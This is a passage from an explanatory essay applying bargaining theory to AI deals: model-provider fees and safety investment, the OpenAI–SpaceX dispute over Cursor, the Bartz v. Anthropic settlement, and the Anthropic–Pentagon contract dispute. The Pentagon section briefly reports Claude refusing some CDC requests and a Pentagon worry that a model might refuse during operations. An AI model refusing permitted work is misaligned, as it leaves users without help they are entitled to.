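where φ is the first party's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. If the provider's weight is 0.6, it gains 30 and the firm gains 20, so they receive 50 each. The totals are equal only because the firm would have earned more without a deal. An analyst who can choose φ after seeing the contract can explain almost any fee, so the weight has to come from somewhere else before the formula predicts anything.

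Caution also affects the result, because payoffs measure how much a party likes an outcome, including its risks. Suppose the parties are dividing 90 that neither would otherwise have. The provider's payoff is proportional to its income, but the firm is a cautious start-up whose payoff is the square root of its income. The product of their payoffs is largest when the provider takes 60 and the start-up 30.

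The fourth axiom is the most disputed. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up with less if it could now get at least as much as before at every level of the other's payoff.

Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose the parties can choose among three contracts, or lotteries over them. One gives each side a gain of 75, another gives the provider 100 and the firm nothing, and the third does the reverse. The Nash solution is 75 each. Now add a contract that gives the provider 100 and the firm 70. A lottery could then give the firm 77.5 while the provider still gets 75, and for any other provider gain, the most the firm could get is at least as high as before. But the Nash solution moves to the new contract, and the firm drops to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each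 party the same fraction of the most it could gain, so both would rise to about 77. In the example with 45 and 55, the two solutions agree because each party could gain at most 50.

### Offers, refusals and the cost of waiting

Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) models bargaining without axioms about the settlement. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or waits a round and makes a counter-offer. They can keep alternating offers indefinitely. A court enforces any accepted offer, but no third party decides the division.

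Waiting is costly because each party values a payoff in the next round at only a fraction of the same payoff now. Let the fraction be 0.9 for the provider, which proposes first, and 0.8 for the firm. The provider then takes

(1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.28

or about 71 per cent of the surplus. If the firm refused, it would make the next offer, and it could keep about 36 per cent in that round. That is worth 0.8 × 36, or about 29 per cent, today. The provider therefore offers 29 per cent, and the firm accepts at once.

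Many other divisions are Nash equilibria of this game, but they depend on empty threats, such as the firm's vow to refuse anything below one half. Rubinstein showed that the game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, which gives the division above.

Making the first offer is an advantage. If the firm made it, the firm would keep 36 per cent, and the provider would get 64 instead of 71. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proved in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that this advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter. When each round takes half as long, the provider gets 70 per cent if it goes first and 66 if it goes second. With very short rounds it gets about 68 per cent either way, which is the Nash bargaining solution with φ = 0.68. If the two parties were equally patient, they would then split the surplus equally, as in Nash's original version.

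This ties the bargaining weight to something an analyst can check in advance. A provider with years of funding can wait longer for a contract than a start-up that will soon run out of money, so the provider should get a better price.

Binmore and his co-authors also considered parties who hurry to settle because the talks might collapse for good, as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon did in 2026. If the risk of collapse in each round is small, the result is again the Nash solution, but the disagreement point is what the parties would get after a collapse, rather than what they earn while the talks continue, as it is when they settle out of impatience.

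An outside option, which is distinct from both of these, is what a party can get by leaving the talks for another deal. It matters only if it is better than what the party would get by staying. Suppose another application firm offers the provider a deal worth 40, and taking it would end the present talks. The provider expects 45 if it stays, so its threat to leave is not credible and the offer does not affect the outcome. If the offer were worth 60, the firm in the present talks would have to match it. The table compares these results with those from mistakenly treating the offer as the provider's disagreement payoff.

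| Offer from elsewhere | Provider and firm, correct | Provider and firm, if mistaken for the disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45, 55 | 45, 55 |
| 40 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 |
| 60 | 60, 40 | 65, 35 |

If the offer were worth more than 70, the two would part, because the firm can earn 30 alone.

### Agreeing on shares before anyone invests

The amount to divide is fixed in these examples, but the revenue from an AI product depends on how much work each side puts in, and each side works harder if it keeps more of that revenue. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a provider and a specialist that trains the provider's model further for a particular use (fine-tuning).

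The game has three stages. First, the provider and the specialist bargain over the provider's share of the revenue. The provider then builds a general model to some level of performance. Finally, the specialist decides how much further to improve it. Better performance brings in more revenue. Working backwards from the specialist's decision shows what a given share would lead to.

Suppose revenue equals performance. The provider pays 0.02 times the square of the performance it adds, and the specialist pays 0.01 times the square of what it adds, so the specialist pays half as much for the same gain. Applying the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to these invented costs gives the following results.

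| How they set the share | Provider's share of revenue | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit | Performance from provider | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider decides alone | 67% | 16.7 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Nash solution | 38% | 13.5 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 40.6 |
| Highest total profit | 33% | 12.5 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 30% | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 42.5 |
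| Specialist decides alone | 0% | 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 50.0 |

Even a provider that could dictate terms would leave the specialist a third of the revenue, because if it took everything, the specialist would add nothing and the provider's profit would fall from 16.7 to 12.5. Laufer and colleagues compare this with Apple, which shares app revenue with outside developers because their apps make its phones more valuable.

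In the example, any share from 0 to 67 per cent is Pareto-optimal, so Pareto optimality rules out only higher shares. Laufer and colleagues treat the bargaining solutions as recommendations about how firms should share within that range, and say explicitly that the solutions do not describe how firms behave. Rubinstein's model is a reason to read the Nash solution as a prediction too, if the two sides know each other's costs and patience.

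When there are many specialists, the product is still sold if one of them walks away, but to a smaller market. Each specialist then does further work on the model, sells it unchanged (Laufer and colleagues call these firms free-riders), or stays out of the deal.

The model covers performance but not safety. If customers paid for safety as they pay for accuracy, the same reasoning would apply, and a party with a small share of the revenue would do little safety work. But the last column of the table is a poor guide to safety, because final performance is highest when the provider contributes nothing, and only the provider can take some precautions, such as keeping dangerous material out of the original training data. A contract that gives nearly all the revenue to the specialist could produce an excellent product built on a carelessly made base model, and a free-rider would sell a product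 with whatever flaws the provider had left in it.

### Paying for safety work after the provider has done it

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) focuses on safety when one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation, and safety training makes them rarer.

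The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much more safety training to do with its own data, and decides how much to produce. Each fee is the Nash bargaining solution between the provider and that firm, taking the other fees as given. The fees together form a Nash equilibrium, so economists call the method Nash-in-Nash. It leaves out deals among the firms, which would matter if they bargained as a group, as copyright holders sometimes do with AI developers.

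If the provider and a firm fail to agree, the firm works without the model while all its rivals have it, and the provider loses one fee. The provider has already paid for its safety training, and that cost is the same with or without a deal, so it does not affect the fee. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

Suppose safety work costing the provider 30 would be worth 50 to one customer. If they split the 50 equally, the fee rises by only 25, so the provider does not do the work. With two such customers, fees rise by 50 in total, which is more than the cost, so the provider does the work. This is why the provider in Tsoy's model invests more when it serves more firms and when its bargaining weight is higher.

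Tsoy finds that the provider may invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit. For example, it collects only about 36 per cent as much safety data as would be best for the industry if its bargaining weight is 0.6, the firms pay by subscription and also do some safety training themselves, and the value of the data to each firm grows with the square root of the amount. The firms would together be willing to pay for more data, but no firm has a reason to do so in its own fee negotiation.

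When a low fee leads the provider to do less safety training, the products do not necessarily become less safe. Each firm adds its own training until more would cost it more than the extra safety is worth. As long as the firms are adding training, any work the provider leaves undone shifts to them, and each firm must repeat what the provider could have done once for all of them. A low fee then wastes money without causing more accidents. The fee affects the products' safety only when the provider does so much training that the firms add none.

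Competition pushes the firms the other way, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Part of its gain therefore comes at their expense. Under the formulas, with three firms selling moderately similar products, a cut in one firm's costs is worth about 1.67 times as much to that firm as to the industry as a whole. The firms therefore do more safety training than would maximise their combined profit. But adding rivals also reduces each firm's profits, which gives it less reason to invest, so total safety can still fall.

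A provider can collect more in total, and invests more in safety, when it charges firms a subscription instead of a fee for each token, the small unit of text that a model processes. A per-token fee, unlike a subscription, raises a firm's cost of serving each customer and makes it lose business to rivals.

Regulators like those the AI Act creates could add a minimum safety standard. In Tsoy's model, a minimum never lowers total safety, though a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market or make firms refuse the provider's AI model. In a 2025 paper by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, however, weak safety rules backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to that paper's leaving out competition and bargaining. Whether a minimum standard is harmless therefore depends on details of the market that a regulator may not know.

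In the model, moving existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider doesn't affect safety. The provider raises its fees to cover the expected cost, and everyone's profits stay the same. New liability usually leads to more safety work if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment can fall.

Competition from rival providers also affects fees more than safety. A firm that could switch to another model at little cost can negotiate a lower fee, but the benefit of one more unit of safety training stays the same. Tsoy calls the rival's model an outside option and enters it in the formula as the firm's disagreement payoff, so any improvement in it lowers the fee. By the reasoning of Binmore and his co-authors, that is right only if the firm can use the rival's model while it is still negotiating,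 as a firm that pays by the month usually can.

Tsoy restricts the model to minor accidents and excludes catastrophic risks. The restriction is important because these firms, like those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, count only their own losses. They would not pay for protection against a harm that fell entirely on third parties, whatever their bargaining weights.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

A dispute in 2026 shows how a change of ownership can affect such a deal. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. Its maker, Anysphere, had bought access to OpenAI's models for nearly four years.

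In April 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX exercised the option in June, and the purchase closed on 14 August. It had already merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that it wanted a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

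Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. The company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the platform, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Cursor would keep the existing models until the cut-off but would not get new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

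The purchase changed what each side would lose without a deal. Cursor now belonged to a company with its own models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in July that one of them, Grok 4.5, was trained alongside Cursor and available in it. Anthropic promised more computing power for its Claude models in Cursor. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of its user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have kept those models by paying OpenAI directly or going through a cloud company. This suggests that Cursor could have managed without a deal, although Truell and Musk, who said he "couldn't care less", had reason to play down the loss even if it mattered.

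OpenAI also had less to lose, because some programmers who missed its models in Cursor might have moved to Codex. The consultancy IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into a way to compete. On this reading, distrust of Musk was at most part of the reason for the withdrawal.

OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access to its models. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily extended access beyond 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and OpenAI said it had improved its own safeguards.

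Bargaining theory can explain both why a provider and a firm end a deal and why they later restore it. In the earlier example, the two companies could earn 100 together, or 20 and 30 apart. If the provider came to expect that misuse by the firm's new owner would cost it 60, the deal would be worth only 40, less than the 50 they could earn apart, and no fee could make both better off. If stronger protections cut the expected loss to 20, the deal would be worth 80, and both could gain again. The protections would then be worth more to the parties than any change in the fee.

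A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI never meant to leave. Its right to cancel was about to lapse, so giving notice preserved its bargaining position while giving up little, and when the deadline came it preferred an extension to carrying out the threat. The public record fits this explanation about as well as the other. A successful threat should have raised the price, so the fee could help distinguish the two, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

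The talks lasted more than three months, whereas the parties in Rubinstein's model agree at once. This is only weak evidence against the model, because the old contract was still running and waiting did little harm to either side, though Cursor went without Astra in the meantime. A simpler explanation for the delay is that OpenAI did not know how SpaceX would behave, while the parties in Rubinstein's model know everything relevant about each other.

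In most of the models above, the parties negotiate only over money. OpenAI and SpaceX also negotiated conduct, which is closer to Tsoy's extension, where the provider is liable for accidents. The provider and the firm then settle the fee and the firm's own safety work in a single bargain, because the provider now cares how carefully the firm behaves. OpenAI had given a similar reason in August, when it said that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers used them. A provider with that concern can offer access to its best model in exchange for safer conduct, but it has the least leverage over a customer like SpaceX that has its own models.

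## Copyright holders bargaining with AI developers

OpenAI and SpaceX had to agree only with each other, but a developer that wants books, news or pictures to train a model faces thousands of copyright holders, who can negotiate separately, join forces or hold out while others sign. The two-party Nash bargaining solution doesn't cover this case because the price a publisher can get depends on whom else the developer could sign and whether the publishers keep bargaining as a group.

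### Coalitions and the core

A coalition is any group of players that could make a deal among themselves, from a single player up to everyone. Its value is the most its members can earn together without outside help.

A simple example has one developer, D, and two publishers, P1 and P2, and counts only the income that AI training adds. D earns 60 if it can train on just one publisher's catalogue and 90 if it can train on both. The second catalogue adds only 30 because much of it overlaps with the first. Every other coalition earns 0, since D alone has nothing to train on and the publishers have no model.

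A division of the 90 is in the core if no coalition could earn more by itself than the division gives its members. D and P1 could earn 60 without P2, so they must receive at least 60 between them, which leaves at most 30 for P2. The same reasoning limits P1 to 30. If P2 demanded 35, D and P1 would share only 55 and could earn more without P2.

The core limits how much the publishers can receive but doesn't guarantee them anything. D could keep the whole 90, and the publishers could not block this by themselves because they earn nothing without D.

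### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that selects a single division. If the parties join one at a time and each receives whatever its arrival adds, a party's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders of joining.

| Order of joining | D | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, P1, P2 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| D, P2, P1 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| P1, D, P2 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
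| P2, D, P1 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| P1, P2, D | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| P2, P1, D | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 20 |

For n parties, party i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v is the value of a coalition, |S| is the number of its members, and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

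Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties: it pays out exactly the total, pays the same to parties that contribute the same to every coalition, pays nothing to a party that never adds anything, and, when two unrelated ventures are combined, pays each party the sum of what it would get from each.

These properties make the Shapley value an attractive standard of fairness, but they don't make D accept 50. In this game the division 50, 20, 20 is in the core, so no coalition would gain by rejecting it. In some other games the Shapley value falls outside the core.

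### Publishers that negotiate as one

If the publishers form a bloc that signs or refuses as one party, D can no longer sign one without the other. With equal bargaining power, D and the bloc split the 90 equally, so the publishers together receive 45 instead of the 40 they received under the Shapley value.

The bloc matters more if the catalogues are perfect substitutes, so that D earns 60 with one or both. The core then gives the publishers nothing, because if P1 asked for even 1, D could turn to P2, which would accept less. The Shapley value gives each publisher 10, but D and P1 would together receive 50 under it and could earn 60 by leaving P2 out. If the publishers bargain as a bloc and split the 60 equally with D, they receive 30 between them.

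Forming a bloc can also leave publishers worse off. If developer D earns 90 with both publishers' catalogues but nothing with only one, each publisher can veto the deal, and the Shapley value gives each of the three parties 30. As a bloc, the publishers would have only one veto between them, and an equal split with D would give them 45 in total instead of 60.

| D's income | Shapley value (D, P1, P2) | Most one publisher can get in the core | Publishers' total by Shapley value | Publishers' total as a bloc |
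|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with one catalogue, 90 with both | 50, 20, 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| 60 with one or both | 40, 10, 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 0 with one catalogue, 90 with both | 30, 30, 30 | 90 | 60 | 45 |

Books used for training are probably closer to substitutes than to the last case, because a model trained on half a million books loses little if one author refuses. The best argument for collective licensing is that the books are valuable together, yet owners who negotiate separately could end up with almost nothing. Separate licensing may also be impractical. Infobae's *Escritores de Stanford demandaron a Anthropic por usar sus libros pirateados* (2026) quotes Paul Goldstein, an intellectual property specialist at Stanford, who considers it impossible in practice for a platform to license millions of works. A single organisation that could license them all would remove much of that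 difficulty.

However, sellers of interchangeable goods who agree on a price are usually called a cartel. The bloc in the second row of the table does not raise the total, which is 60 either way, so the publishers' 30 comes out of D's income. A large developer could absorb that cost more easily than a start-up. Defenders of collective licensing can reply that if writers earn nothing from training, there will be less new writing to train on, a loss that a one-off game leaves out. This argument is stronger for news than for old novels, which already exist.

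A bloc of publishers whose catalogues are substitutes is also fragile. Each publisher in it gets 15, so D could offer P1 20 to sign alone and still keep 40, leaving P2 with nothing. To hold the bloc together, the publishers would need a binding agreement not to sign alone. When the second catalogue adds 30, the bloc is more stable, because D and P1 already receive 67.5 together and could earn only 60 without P2.

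### Bartz v. Anthropic

A class action helps copyright holders bargain as a bloc. Once a court certifies the class, it includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out by a deadline, so nobody has to recruit them individually. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson brought one against Anthropic in August 2024 over books it had copied to train its Claude models.

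The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued on 23 June by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, held that training Claude on books was fair use, which needs no permission under American law. Judge William Alsup ruled the same about scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but he found that Anthropic had infringed copyright by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out that he left open whether pirating a book solely for training could be fair use.

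A trial over the pirated copies was due in December 2025, but the two sides signed a term sheet in August, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed works. A book qualified if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

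The court estimated the payment at about $3,000 per work before costs and fees. Owners claimed 91.3 per cent of the works, and the unclaimed money goes to those owners. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan, who puts the payment at $3,127 per claimed work after the lawyers' fees. The judge had cut those fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million.

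According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, a first instalment of about 70 per cent was scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026, with the rest to follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund. Milan has received hers, about $2,200 per work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026). Two groups of lawyers had appealed over fees in August, and a class member later appealed over the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, but the first payments still went ahead.

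### A trial as the disagreement point

Without a settlement, the two sides would have gone to trial. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, but the court notes that the most common award is the ordinary minimum of $750. For the 482,460 works on the list, damages could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion. The Indian Express's *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* puts the potential damages in the hundreds of billions, which would require a much longer list of works.

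If both sides expected the same award and would have spent the same amount on a trial, the Nash bargaining solution would equal the expected award, because they would evenly split the money saved on lawyers. The fund comes to $3,109 per listed work. That would be the expected award if, for example, a trial had a 1.6 per cent chance of yielding the maximum for every work and otherwise yielded $750 per work.

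The true odds could have been quite different, because both sides had reasons to be cautious. A verdict near the maximum could have ruined Anthropic, and a company that fears ruin will pay more than the expected award to avoid it. The class could have lost at trial and received nothing. Even if it had won, the award might not have stood, since courts have worried that huge statutory awards to a large class may violate the defendant's right to due process.

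The bloc was also at risk of breaking up, because Anthropic had already asked an appeals court to overturn the certification of the class when the parties settled. If it had succeeded, each owner would have had to sue alone or find others to sue with. The court accepted about $27 million as the value of the class lawyers' time, past and projected. No author hoping for $750 would pay anything close to that, so without the class most members would probably have received nothing. Graeber told NPR, in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026), that he was proud "a ragtag bunch of authors", later joined by publishers, had held together.

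The court counted 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works, less than 0.4 per cent of the list. The novelists Tobias Wolff and Chang-rae Lee are among the owners who opted out and are now suing Anthropic for the full $150,000 per work. Ignoring legal costs, opting out is worthwhile for an owner who sees more than about a 2 per cent chance of winning that amount. Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed a group of joined lawsuits, so they have formed a smaller coalition.

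If the settlement were in the core, no group of members would gain by leaving. The low number of opt-outs is only weak evidence of this, because a group can leave only if its members find one another and a lawyer willing to take the case. The owners of unregistered books had even less leverage. They can still sue, but American law generally denies statutory damages to owners who register too late, so they would have to prove their actual losses.

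The members also had to divide the money among themselves. By default an author and a publisher split the payment equally if their contract is still in force. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stands to receive about $21 million. According to Writer Beware, many authors feel that they suffered most of the harm and should not have to share. If a claim needs the consent of both, the Shapley value also splits it equally, because the split depends on what each party adds to the deal and not on who suffered more. An author who has recovered the rights keeps the whole payment. The Shapley value gives the same result, because the publisher then adds nothing.

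### The price of a training licence

The $3,000 is better understood as compensation for piracy than as the price of training a model on a book. The settlement releases Anthropic only from claims about copying up to August 2025 and gives it no licence for the future. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and it says it trained none of its commercially released models on them.

The fair-use ruling makes a licence less valuable. If a developer can legally buy a copy of each book, scan it and train on the result, it no longer needs a publisher's consent. Suppose that D could earn 80 this way after paying for the copies, and that a licence from each publisher would add 5 through cleaner files and less legal risk. The Shapley value then gives each publisher 2.5 instead of 20. If the two publishers formed a bloc, it would receive 5, the same total they would get separately. The publishers'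 payoffs therefore depend more on what D can legally do without them than on whether they join forces.

HarperCollins confirmed in November 2024, before that ruling, that it would license some of its older non-fiction to an AI company, which press reports identified as Microsoft. The fee was $5,000 per title for three years, split equally between author and publisher, and a book was included only if its author agreed. Nobody then knew whether an American court would allow training without a licence, so a developer was also paying to avoid a lawsuit. The fee was higher than the Bartz payment and bought permission for future training.

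The Indian Express quotes Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, as saying that the ruling "remains the law today". That overstates the ruling's force, because one district judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. Infobae reports more than 70 other infringement suits against AI companies. The Authors Guild is working with Congress on a law that would require developers to license the books they use. Such a law would restore the publishers' position in the original example, where D earns nothing alone.

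Owners can also use contracts and technical barriers to stop a developer from taking material without a deal. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that Canadian news publishers accuse Anthropic of breaching their websites' terms and bypassing technical protections. Reddit is suing Anthropic for breach of contract, among other claims. Anthropic disputes the allegations. These methods may suit news sites and forums better than book publishers, because a developer can buy a book in a shop without agreeing to any terms about training.

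### Paying owners by Shapley value

A collective licence also needs a rule for dividing the fee. A flat rate per work is simple, but it pays the same for a book that greatly improved the model as for one that made little difference. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes paying according to each work's contribution, using the Shapley Royalty Share.

The method applies to one generated work at a time, such as a picture. It assigns each coalition of copyright owners a value based on how likely a model trained on their data would be to generate that picture. Each owner's Shapley value is the average amount by which their data raises the value of a coalition they join. Owners receive payments in proportion to their Shapley values. A painter gets a large share if their work makes the picture more likely regardless of which other artists are in the training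 data.

In the experiments, the method identified the sources most relevant to a generated artwork, but a payment scheme also has to get the smaller shares right, and most owners would have small ones. Only the copyright owners are players in this game, so the shares determine how to divide royalties among them, not how much the developer should pay in total.

An exact calculation requires the value of every possible coalition of owners, and n owners can form 2ⁿ coalitions. Ten owners can form 1,024 and 20 can form more than a million, and finding each value in principle requires training a model on a different set of data. An exact calculation is therefore infeasible for the 482,460 works in the Bartz settlement.

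Averaging over a sample of the orders in which owners could join takes less computation than using all of them, but the estimates can be unstable. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, and this variation may be much larger than the effect of one book. If the standard deviation of each measurement is 100 times an owner's true contribution, averaging 10,000 measurements reduces the typical error to the size of that contribution. Treating each publisher as a single owner would make the calculation easier, but the publisher and its authors would still need a rule for dividing its share.

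Owners could also manipulate the shares by splitting their works. Suppose two owners have interchangeable catalogues and each receives half of a fixed pool of royalties. One of them divides its catalogue between two companies, and either half alone would still meet the developer's needs. The method then counts three equal contributors and gives each a third, so the owner that split collects two-thirds without adding any works. Owners of substitutes therefore have reason to combine when they bargain with a developer and to split up when they divide the proceeds.

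A flat rate per work has a similar weakness, since an author could publish one long book as three short ones. The US District Court for the Northern District of California largely avoided the problem in Bartz by tying each payment to a copyright registration number on a fixed list. The owners had also registered their books before anyone knew there would be a payout. A permanent licensing scheme would lack that protection, because authors and publishers would know the payment rule before releasing new works.

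## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could not agree on two clauses of a contract. The department had used Claude since 2024, and both sides said they valued it. The talks ended with the government declaring Anthropic a risk to national security and Anthropic suing the government. This outcome does not fit Nash's and Rubinstein's models, in which two parties who can both gain from a deal always make one.

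### Two limits and a deadline

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the talks, drawing on emails and sworn statements. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December Amodei exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

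Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

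Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In an internal memo that leaked on 4 March, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the memo's tone and added that even OpenAI had later called its announcement confusing.

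Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

### What each side argued

The Pentagon argues that officials who answer to the President and the public should decide how the military fights. In its view, existing law already limits what those officials may order, and a supplier that adds its own rules could leave soldiers with a model that refuses to help during an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates this risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

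Michael also pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the ethics of the operation or something else. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in that operation.

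Amodei gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law would still allow much of what he wanted to prevent. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and offered to help with the handover.

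### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that one designation was unlawful and that officials had punished the company for publicly criticising them. She also blocked the wider measures that Trump and Hegseth had announced on 27 February.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person". The majority held that how Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit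 Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required malicious intent.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the injunction protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

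### What a threat does

Nash's first bargaining model took the disagreement point as given. In the version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* that he published in 1953, the parties choose it. Each announces a threat, meaning what it will do if the talks fail, and they then settle on the Nash bargaining solution with the threatened payoffs as the disagreement point. If they can transfer payoffs one for one and a deal is worth V in total, the first party receives

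½(V + t₁ − t₂)

where t₁ and t₂ are their payoffs if both carry out their threats. Only the difference between t₁ and t₂ matters, so a party can gain by threatening something that would hurt it, as long as it would hurt the other more.

The table applies this to a deal worth 100, with invented payoffs.

| If the talks fail | Pentagon without a deal | Anthropic without a deal | Pentagon's share of a deal | Anthropic's share of a deal |
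|---|---|---|---|---|
| They part on good terms | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| The Pentagon designates Anthropic | 10 | −40 | 75 | 25 |
| The Pentagon designates and Anthropic sues | 0 | −20 | 60 | 40 |

In this example, the threat of designation gains the Pentagon 25 if Anthropic believes it, and the prospect of a lawsuit reduces that gain by 15. The real threat was also large compared with the business at stake. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions" in 2026 alone.

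Nash assumed that a party must carry out its threat if the talks fail. Without that assumption, the Pentagon's threat in the table to designate Anthropic is not credible. Once Anthropic has refused, the Pentagon gets 20 from parting on good terms but only 10 from designating Anthropic, or 0 if Anthropic sues. Anthropic's threat to sue is credible, because it gets −20 from suing and −40 from accepting the designation.

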